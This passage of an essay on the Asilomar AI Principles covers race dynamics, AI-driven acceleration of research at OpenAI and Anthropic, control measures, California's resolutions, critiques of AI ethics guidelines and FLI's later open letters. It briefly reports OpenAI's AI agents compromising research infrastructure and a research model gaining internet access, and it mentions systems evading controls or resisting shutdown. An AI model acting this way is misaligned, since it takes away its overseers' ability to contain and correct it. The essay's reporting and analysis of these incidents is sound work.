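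By then, leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for slower progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that over one weekend in September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the industry to slow down that month. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for the company's share sale, concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. On his reading, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

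A developer can sincerely want a slower race without slowing down. Suppose two companies each have a new model ready and can spend another three months testing it. If both test, each earns $5 billion. If only one tests, it earns $1 billion, while its rival gets to market first and earns $8 billion. If neither tests, accidents put customers off and each earns $3 billion. Whatever the other company does, each earns more by skipping the tests, so both skip them and each ends up $2 billion worse off than if both had tested. Signing a principle doesn't change what each company earns. That would change only if each could see whether the other was testing and would lose something by cheating.

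Openness can also speed up the race. When METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, investigated Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic had found a faster way to do AI research, publishing it would have helped its rivals speed up. Keeping it secret would also have protected Anthropic's lead. Principle 4 asks for a culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency" as if the three always went together, but a company in this position could argue that it was avoiding a race by being less transparent.

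### Only one kind of arms race

The title of Principle 18, "AI Arms Race", is also broader than its text, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Hibbard, who had signed a 2015 letter against them, thought the principle was good, but he pointed out that AI was becoming an essential tool for military, economic and political competition in general. Principle 18 would not apply, for example, if two countries competed to build AI that shuts down each other's power grids.

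No single country or company can clearly break the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons, because the first government to build such a weapon has no competitor yet, and the second can say that it is only catching up. The researchers and company founders at Asilomar included few people who could start such a race.

The Future of Life Institute's June 2018 pledge on the same weapons is much clearer. Its signatories, now 5,218 by the institute's count, agreed that people should never leave "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. An engineer who writes targeting software can tell whether the pledge applies to their work. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, but by the end of 2025 they had not agreed on a binding treaty.

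### When AI improves AI

In 2017, machines that improve themselves were a subject for a panel discussion. By 2026, two leading companies were publishing progress reports on them.

Principle 22 covers AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". A company can deny that it has any such systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and says, "We are not there yet." Under that definition, Principle 22 requires safety measures only once people are no longer involved in the process, which is late to start on them. Under a looser definition, it has applied since coding assistants began fixing bugs in the software used to train their successors.

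OpenAI is somewhere between the two. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had built what it called an automated research intern. It carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, still under human supervision. In mid-August, AI agents did 3.1 working days of work for every day that OpenAI's human researchers did. But people still chose what to work on, and over the previous six months they had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

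The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is strongest for Anthropic, because an outside group, METR, spent 11 weeks on an assessment there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff studied internal data, interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Depending on the method, the estimated pace of improvement ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

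Doubling the pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' output, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument goes like this:

1. Models get better because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally adds one unit of progress a year, making two in total. If the total doubles to four while computing power still adds one, better methods must add three, which is three times as much as before.
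2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the output takes nine times the labour.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still.

Cotra roughly estimates that AI must be making each researcher about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a figure of about 12. The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. With the same equal shares, a pace 1.1 times the old one would need only 1.4 times the labour, and a pace 2.9 times the old one would need about 23 times.

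Which figure is right may not matter for Principle 22, because the drafters wrote "could lead to", and even the lowest estimate leaves open that the pace could rise quickly later. On a literal reading of "could", the principle already applies to both companies, unless they can argue that their systems don't meet the "designed to" condition.

### What counts as strict

If the principle applies, the companies need "strict safety and control measures". OpenAI's measures in 2026 certainly disrupted its work. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)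 reported that the company had postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run and was rewriting its safety rules. Another pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the resulting system. The most advanced training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models keep testing the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

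Few companies stop their most valuable work several times in a year for safety reasons, so by ordinary commercial standards this is strict. But OpenAI introduced many of these measures after its models had got past the old ones. Supporters and critics can therefore agree that the company stopped after something went wrong, but disagree about whether to call that strict.

The restrictions also slowed OpenAI's research less than it might seem. On 7 August the company confined Astra, its most advanced class of model at the time, to more secure research environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If Astra had been using 100 units, the other models would have been using roughly 293,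 and the total would have dropped from about 393 to 384, or just over 2%. OpenAI published these figures and warned that computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when a company restricts one use of it. The restrictions may have worked if strict control means keeping a dangerous model contained, but they did very little if it means slowing the process by which AI improves AI.

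Strictness could also mean doing whatever it takes to make self-improving AI safe. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement with AI that stays aligned. The supervised AI researcher it wants to build by 2028 would fall short of full self-improvement, and the company says it will slow or stop if it can't make a system safe enough. But nobody can yet specify measures that would be strict enough in this sense.

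Anthropic tried to be more precise by giving a number. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, as long as AI is plausibly the cause. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the same report, where Anthropic said that it might plausibly have passed 2 overall. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97, which is consistent with the public statement, but the public wasn't told how close that figure was to the threshold.

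The company's position then changed within days. On 2 November it told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. In the same filing, Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude, its AI, design and build later models without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of current ones. In a document dated 9 November, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

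METR could dispute Anthropic's claims because the company had committed to something definite. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Nobody could have reviewed the company's compliance with Principle 22 in this way, because the principle contains nothing to measure.

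A precise threshold does not guarantee strict control. Anthropic chose the number, judged whether it had reached it and decided how much of the evidence the public could see. METR could disclose that material had been redacted, but not what the material was. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that Max Tegmark and FLI, which had published Principle 22, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

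### Benefit and control

Under Principle 23, people should develop superintelligence to benefit "all humanity rather than one state or organization". Because the principle covers development, it applies to companies working toward superintelligence, even though none says it has built one.

The United States government began to control the release of advanced models in 2026. An executive order in June called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October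 2026, describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

One state barred everyone from using two models for 19 days. Whether this went against Principle 23 depends on the state's reasons. If officials spend the 30 days before a release checking whether a model could help criminals attack hospitals anywhere, and tell the developer what to fix, everyone benefits, including people in countries that had no say. If they spend that time using the model to find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, and keep quiet about them, only one state benefits. The two cases look identical from outside, since the order, the access and the delay are the same.

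The principle covers who benefits from superintelligence but not who controls it. Many people would say the two are connected, because whoever controls a superintelligence will probably look after themselves first. OpenAI has written that for advanced AI to benefit all of humanity, it "must be democratically governed". The American government is democratic, but its voters belong to a country with about 4% of the world's population.

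The phrase "one organization" raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as letting its founders stay largely in charge indefinitely through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. The company was about to sell shares to investors who expected a return. Anthropic can reply that a few committed founders will protect that mission better than the stock market would, and that its customers benefit as well as its shareholders. Almost any company can say that it benefits both itself and humanity, and Principle 23 gives no way to tell when it has put its own benefit ahead of humanity's.

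### Standards without a judge

A principle that nobody can enforce may still be worth having, because critics can publicly remind people of what they promised. The Asilomar Principles have had some use of this kind. The Servitor's *Remember the Asilomar Principles?*, a blog post written seven years after the conference, reprinted Principle 22, asked whether people were following the principles and answered, "No. Not really." It singled out Musk, and the criticism is more damaging because he had signed them.

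But a critic who relies on a vague standard will have trouble showing that a company has violated it. If the blogger told OpenAI that its measures weren't strict, the company could cite the pauses and the 35-second stop as evidence that they were. Blue and Hogan went further, arguing that voluntary principles like these strengthen the industry's control over how society governs AI. They also objected to treating cooperation as good in itself, since open conflict also plays a part in making policy. In their view, if AI companies promised to cooperate on safety, the public could have less say, because the companies would decide among themselves what counts as safe.

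The principles' vagueness would matter less if they had shaped the companies' detailed safety policies, which could supply the missing numbers. OpenAI's own accounts point to other influences. OpenAI (2023) presented its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing the most serious risks, as part of its progress on voluntary commitments it had made that July. OpenAI (2026) published a further framework in May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, including a California law and a European code of practice.

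This doesn't rule out indirect influence. Blue and Hogan, who are critical of the principles, credit them with helping to set the agenda for later lists of AI principles, and people may absorb an idea without remembering where they met it. But a similar idea in a company's policy wouldn't show that the idea came from Asilomar. A rule about AI that speeds up AI research could draw as much on I. J. Good's 1965 argument as on Principle 22.

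## How governments and critics used the principles

The principles' influence is easier to trace in California than in the companies' safety policies, because the state's legislators voted on a text into which they had copied all 23 principles. Scholars have compared the principles with dozens of similar lists, and some have argued that such lists do little good or even some harm.

### California's endorsement

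In April 2018, Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). Most of the resolution is the text of the principles, which follows a preamble about AI's growing abilities and the conference. The Legislature supported the principles as "guiding values" for developing AI and for making public policy about it, but the resolution only required the Assembly's chief clerk to send Kiley copies.

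LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors, 52 of them Democrats and 20 Republicans, and a Senate vote of 39 to 0 on 30 August. The next day, the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) announced that the state had "unanimously adopted legislation". That wording overstates the measure's weight, because a California resolution expresses legislators' opinion, has no force of law and never goes to the governor, according to Capitol Weekly's *Resolutions used in the California Legislature*. The article's example of a concurrent resolution is one that recognised Infrastructure Week. FLI called the vote historic but conceded that the principles set no enforceable policies.

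The resolution's supporters wanted different things from it. Kiley said it would help "reinforce California's competitive edge" in AI. In the same announcement, Jessica Cussins of FLI said the world needed new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". The text could win votes both from people who wanted California to stay ahead and from people who feared a race, though they might have disagreed about funding.

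In June 2023 another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, two weeks after AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Assembly adopted ACR 96 by 74 votes to 0. Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) lists no step after its referral to a Senate committee on 23 August. On the same day, the Secretary of State filed Senate Concurrent Resolution 17, in which the Legislature backed a different list, the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which covers matters such as discrimination and data privacy but not superintelligence. Neither resolution committed the state to spending or enforcing anything, so legislators could support both lists without deciding which mattered more.

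*23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of ACR 96, shows how officials read the text. The staff wrote that the principles were meant to put people's wellbeing above corporate profits and that they encouraged uses of AI that benefit the environment, but none of the 23 mentions profits or the environment. The staff also wrote that the measure "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in the May statement. Yet Principle 21, printed on the previous page of the analysis, calls for efforts to deal with "catastrophic or existential risks". Perhaps they only meant that the principle doesn't describe any particular threat. Even so, the staff didn't seem to think the principles covered existential risk, five years after FLI had persuaded the legislature to endorse them.

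Nobody had registered support for ACR 96 or opposition to it when the staff wrote their analysis. A binding bill, SB 1047, was received very differently the following year. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take safety precautions and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, had welcomed the 2018 resolution as a "historic step". In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) complained of "furious lobbying against the bill" by companies that wanted to play by their own rules. The companies had little reason to fight the resolutions, which would have required nothing of them.

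California got a law in September 2025, when Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An official can check whether a company has published a framework much more easily than whether it has adopted a guiding value.

### What the comparative studies counted

FLI's list was an early one in a wave. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, found 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. They read each one and sorted its contents under eleven headings:

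| Principle | Documents (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Beneficence, the nearest to FLI's "beneficial", appeared in just under half, and the documents rarely defined it. Companies tended to write about benefits to their customers, while other issuers named "society", "humanity" or "all sentient creatures". Jobin and colleagues also found it unclear who should enforce the principles, so the Asilomar Principles were not unusual in naming no one to judge compliance.

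*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) sorted the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes and found fairness and non-discrimination in every document. The consensus appears stronger than in the larger study, but it depends on how broadly each theme is defined. The Asilomar Principles were among the 36 documents, yet none of the 23 principles mentions bias or discrimination. They fit the theme only if the principles on shared benefit or human rights count as fairness.

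*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) has a similar problem in its coding. Thilo Hagendorff, a German ethicist, compared 21 major guidelines, including Asilomar's. He credited FLI with covering "fairness, non-discrimination, justice", but wrote that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats. His explanation was that people with a technical background had written most of them, and that real experts tended to find the idea of strong AI absurd. He normally ignored isolated mentions, but made an exception for guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions. He counted only 646 words in the Asilomar Principles, so Principle 21's mention of existential risks should have counted.

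Like the staff in Sacramento, Hagendorff went through the list and reported that its best-known worry was missing. The organisers had wanted to make such worries respectable, and in an odd way they succeeded, because the long-term principles were so unobtrusive that two careful readers missed them.

The resemblance between the lists is also poor evidence that FLI influenced the others, because the similarities may come from shared sources. FLI's team had compiled its draft from existing reports, including the White House's, which is one of the 84 documents.

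### From Asilomar to the OECD

One possible line of influence runs through Europe. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) analysed 47 principles from six prominent documents. They left out Asilomar's five principles on research issues, but the other 18 were still more than any other document supplied. They grouped the 47 under five headings. Four came from medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The fifth was explicability, which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

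*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) had already presented the five principles as a basis for a "Good AI Society". Francesca Rossi, who had helped to organise the San Juan conference, was a co-author. According to Floridi and Cowls, the European Commission's expert group on AI then largely adopted the framework in its guidelines. Those guidelines influenced the AI recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and 42 countries signed up to the recommendation. Floridi chaired AI4People and sat on the Commission's expert group, so he knew the history at first hand but was also describing the success of his own work.

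FLI's text was one of six documents that Floridi and Cowls used for their framework of five principles, which in turn contributed to an agreement among 42 governments. The framework would very probably have been the same without FLI's text, because three of the other five documents contain all five principles by Floridi and Cowls's own count. Those three came from the University of Montreal, an ethics group at the European Commission and a committee of the House of Lords.

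Floridi and Cowls's five principles kept little of what was distinctive about the Asilomar list, and a diplomat who read only those five would have no reason to think about superintelligence. Floridi and Cowls omitted the list's five research principles, including Race Avoidance. They made recursive self-improvement an example under "do no harm", next to privacy. They also put Capability Caution in the heading of that section, although it is a warning about what people should assume, not an instruction to avoid harm.

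A citation also doesn't show that anybody acted differently. Hagendorff reports an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), who asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to make eleven ethical decisions about software. Only some of them saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any decision.

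Hagendorff concluded that the effect of such codes is "almost zero", but the experiment does not support a claim that strong. If half of the 168 people saw the code, opinion was evenly divided, and the code had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 percentage points or more between the two groups about one time in five. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a real effect of that size. Reading a code once before answering questions is also different from working for years among colleagues who take it seriously. Still, the result counts against the hope that publishing principles is enough.

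Hagendorff's own example of ethics changing a decision is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, an American military project, after employees protested. The employees could make trouble for Google if it ignored them, but a company faces no such trouble for ignoring a list of principles unless someone enforces them.

### Too general to act on

*Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) compared AI with medicine, whose four principles are just as abstract. It argued that AI development lacks medicine's common aim and duties to the patient, long professional history, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Unlike surgeons, who may lose the right to practise if they ignore a patient's interests, programmers who ignore the user's interests have no licence to lose and may get a bonus if the product sells. Mittelstadt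 also warned against celebrating agreement on principles when it hides deep political disagreement.

In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) proposed that people should look for tensions between principles and study how to resolve them. The Asilomar list contains many such tensions. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 photographs for training a system to recognise skin cancer, but only 300 show dark skin, so the system often misses cancers in dark-skinned patients. Under Principle 14, AI should benefit as many people as possible, which is a reason to collect many more photographs of dark skin. Under Principle 12, people should control the data they generate, and many of these patients may refuse. The hospital can respect their refusal and keep a system that works badly for them, or use the photographs anyway. The list includes no guidance on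 how to choose.

Jobin and colleagues noticed the same conflict between larger, more diverse datasets and people's control over their data. They concluded that unresolved conflicts of this kind could undermine a global agenda for ethical AI.

Defenders can reply that general principles were never meant to be enough on their own. Floridi and Cowls saw their framework as an "architecture" within which others could write laws, technical standards and industry rules. They also filled the gap in Principle 16 by adding that people should be able to take back any decision they hand to AI, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

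This reply has some force, because Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine also supports it. Medicine's principles are vague too, but they are useful because courts, licensing boards and teaching hospitals decide what they mean in practice. In 2017 nobody had agreed to build anything similar for AI. Hagendorff wanted ethicists to get much closer to the technical work. He recommended datasheets, a proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, in which the makers of a dataset record how they collected it, what it contains and what it was for. The hospital's datasheet would have shown that only 3% of the photographs were of dark skin. A doctor would then have known about the problem before relying on the system, though the two principles would still have conflicted.

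### Whose decision, and whether to build

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019) examined the assumptions behind the wording of well-known statements on ethical AI. They argued that the statements borrow the language of critics but fit it into a narrow view in which AI is coming anyway and experts should guide it. The debate is then about how to build AI well, which leaves people who oppose a particular system altogether with no obvious way to join in.

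Much of the Asilomar text fits this description. In its introduction, FLI wrote that AI's "continued development", guided by the principles, "will offer amazing opportunities". Principle 3 is that there should be "constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers", with no mention of the public. Principle 16 does allow people to choose "whether" to delegate decisions, but it doesn't specify which people. For example, a warehouse owner could decide to replace supervisors with an AI system without giving the packers a say.

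The California legislators accepted both assumptions. They wrote in their preamble that AI was "poised to disrupt" medicine, law and education. They credited the principles to "AI researchers, economists, legal scholars, ethicists, and philosophers", leaving out the company founders who had also been at Asilomar.

Hagendorff's harsher accusation was that industry guidelines suggest to legislators that companies can govern themselves and that specific laws are unnecessary. California's record in 2023 gives this at most weak support. The committee staff's analysis of ACR 96 listed other AI measures, including one to create a state Office of Artificial Intelligence and another to regulate automated decision tools. Both had stalled in the committees that consider what bills cost, while ACR 96 went onto the calendar for uncontroversial business. But bills that cost money often stall in those committees,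 and nothing in the analysis suggests that legislators thought the principles made the other measures unnecessary.

FLI's own conduct is the best answer to Hagendorff's accusation. After the veto of SB 1047, Aguirre called for legislation "at the state, federal, and global levels" to hold companies to their commitments. FLI, at least, did not treat voluntary principles as a substitute for law, though nothing in the text prevents a company from doing so.

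The criticism about experts is harder to answer. One reply is that people who understand a technology are likely to notice its dangers first, and that very few legislators in January 2017 were thinking about machines that improve themselves. That is a good reason to listen to experts on what might happen, but a weaker reason to let them decide what counts as a benefit, because the packers know more than any computer scientist about what it is like to work for the new boss. The principles treat both kinds of question the same way.

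The assumption that AI was coming anyway was fairly accurate as a forecast, since AI did advance very quickly. It is weaker as an argument, because people who expected AI to arrive caused some of that progress by deciding to build it first.

### Distraction and borrowed aims

Six months before the Asilomar conference, Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, wrote in The New York Times that hand-wringing about the singularity distracted from harm that AI was already doing. One example in her article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016), was software that American courts used to predict who would commit further crimes. Journalists had found that it was about twice as likely to wrongly label a black defendant high-risk as a white one. Crawford thought a superintelligent machine might well be the greatest threat that the wealthy white men who dominated the discussion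 could imagine, but that other people already faced worse ones.

FLI's January 2017 principles only partly answered her. Principle 8 requires AI systems used in court decisions to explain themselves, but a system can do that and still discriminate, for example by counting how often the police have stopped someone in a neighbourhood where stops are routine. The list includes a principle on superintelligence and one on self-improving machines, but none on bias.

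*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) argued that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task, grew out of seven overlapping movements that inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for these movements, which include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. The paper argued that people who promise paradise from AGI and people who warn that it may kill everyone belong to the same tradition, and that both make AGI seem more important than anything else. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) described how a community with roots in effective altruism and longtermism sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, prize competitions and research.

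The history supports part of this, since Bostrom had been a transhumanist organiser and eight of FLI's 2015 grants went to effective altruists. People could support the name "beneficial AI" without knowing any of that. But FLI was open about its interest in existential risk, and many of the researchers who signed had no interest in transhumanism. The origin of an idea also doesn't determine whether it is true. A machine that resists being switched off would be dangerous no matter who first described the risk.

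Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument that doesn't depend on anyone's history. Engineers test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, such as the maximum load on a bridge. Gebru and Torres argued that nobody can specify those conditions for a system meant to do everything, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. They concluded that people should build systems with defined purposes instead. This is a serious objection to Principle 6, under which AI systems should be "verifiably" safe "where applicable and feasible". If they are right, verifying safety isn't feasible for the most powerful systems, so the principle doesn't require it for the very systems that worried FLI.

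As for distraction, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI*, called the division into two camps a mistake, because the two sets of problems are connected. For example, a judge needs to know why the court software rates someone as dangerous, and researchers who worry about superintelligence also want to know why an AI system reaches its conclusions.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed that scholars with near-term and long-term concerns about AI should cooperate without settling their differences. Using Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, they argued that both groups could support the same policies while keeping their own perspectives. A rule that developers must report serious accidents would suit both, because the reports would cover near-term problems such as unfair refusals of credit and long-term ones such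 as systems that evade their controls.

The proposal works best when a policy serves both camps without dividing resources between them. If the office that receives the reports has ten investigators and assigns eight to systems that evade controls, only two are left for unfair refusals of credit, and the camps have to argue over how to divide the staff. Crawford's complaint was about attention, which is also limited. Stix and Maas's approach is more specific than FLI's, since people who agree to an accident-reporting rule know what they have agreed to.

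*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out other concerns. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. People worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

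This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so more worry about one risk means less about another. It tells us less about funders and officials, who do have fixed budgets, and a survey headline influences people much less than years of conferences. The comparative studies also offer some evidence against the claim. If talk of superintelligence had crowded out present harms among the people who write guidelines, existential risk should be prominent in their documents. But fairness appears in 68 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read, and existential risk isn't among the eleven headings they used.

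The committee staff in Sacramento wrote their analysis weeks after the statement on extinction and quoted the statement in full. They then recommended the Asilomar principles as a guide for policy on facial recognition, licence plate readers and social media feeds.

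## FLI's later letters and who would sign them

California's legislators gave up nothing by endorsing the Asilomar Principles. From 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published texts calling for action that a company could visibly refuse, so signing would have meant a large sacrifice for some signatories. In May 2023, another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), took almost the opposite approach, publishing a sentence about human extinction that did not call for any particular action.

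| Text | Demand | Danger named | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Propaganda, lost jobs, "loss of control of our civilization" | Over 30,000 by September 2023 |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | "A global priority" | Extinction | Hundreds by September 2023 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 22 October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions are met | From economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction" | Over 700 at launch, 134,015 by FLI's latest count |
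| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 4 March 2026 | 33 principles, including the 2025 prohibition | Replacement of humans, concentrated power | 908 people and 313 organisations by 5 December 2026 |

### The pause letter

In 2015 Tegmark and Russell had denied wanting to slow AI research. The March 2023 letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies wouldn't agree to pause.

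The letter quotes the Asilomar principle that advanced AI should be managed with "commensurate care and resources", then complains that "this level of planning and management is not happening". Because the principle gives no figure, its signatories, such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, could have replied that their companies were already complying. The drafters therefore had to set specific terms themselves, and they chose a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

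The letter also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their computing power grew. The letter called for much the same measures, but immediately: "We agree. That point is now."

The letter also criticized companies much more harshly than anything FLI had published in 2015 or 2017. It described an "out-of-control race" and objected to leaving decisions about humanity's future to "unelected tech leaders", some of whom had attended Asilomar as FLI's guests.

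The Future of Life Institute (FLI) still had trouble defining its demand precisely. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that FLI wasn't asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on sale. But the letter covers systems "more powerful" than GPT-4, while the FAQs refer to models "larger" than GPT-4. A small model can outperform a large one, so a company could have complied with the FAQs while violating the letter.

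According to The Decoder, the letter's early signatories included Musk, Russell, three DeepMind researchers and Emad Mostaque, co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI. Bengio's research institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Six months later, The Guardian (2023) reported that the letter had more than 30,000 signatories but had not stopped companies from developing the most ambitious systems.

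### Extinction in one sentence

About two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. FLI had avoided mentioning this danger in its 2015 letter. But the statement doesn't specify who should prioritize the risk or what they should do about it, so a company director could sign it and still approve a larger training run.

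The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement on AI extinction risk. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that the organisers verified signatures by e-mail or personal contact, and that "leaders from Meta have not signed". Of the 50 signatories CAIS lists first, 20 had listed jobs at companies developing AI.

Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, is on the list too. That panel seems very unlikely to have published that sentence, though his signature doesn't show that he had come to think extinction likely.

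CAIS said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Scott Alexander had used the same term for what happened at Asilomar. A verified signature on a statement that includes the word "extinction" is better evidence of someone's beliefs than applause in a conference hall, although it doesn't show how worried they are.

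### From a pause to a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 700 people had signed when FLI released it on 22 October 2025, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). That evening, the Future of Life Institute (2025) claimed over 15,000. The statement's website gives 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while FLI's page of open letters gives 134,015.

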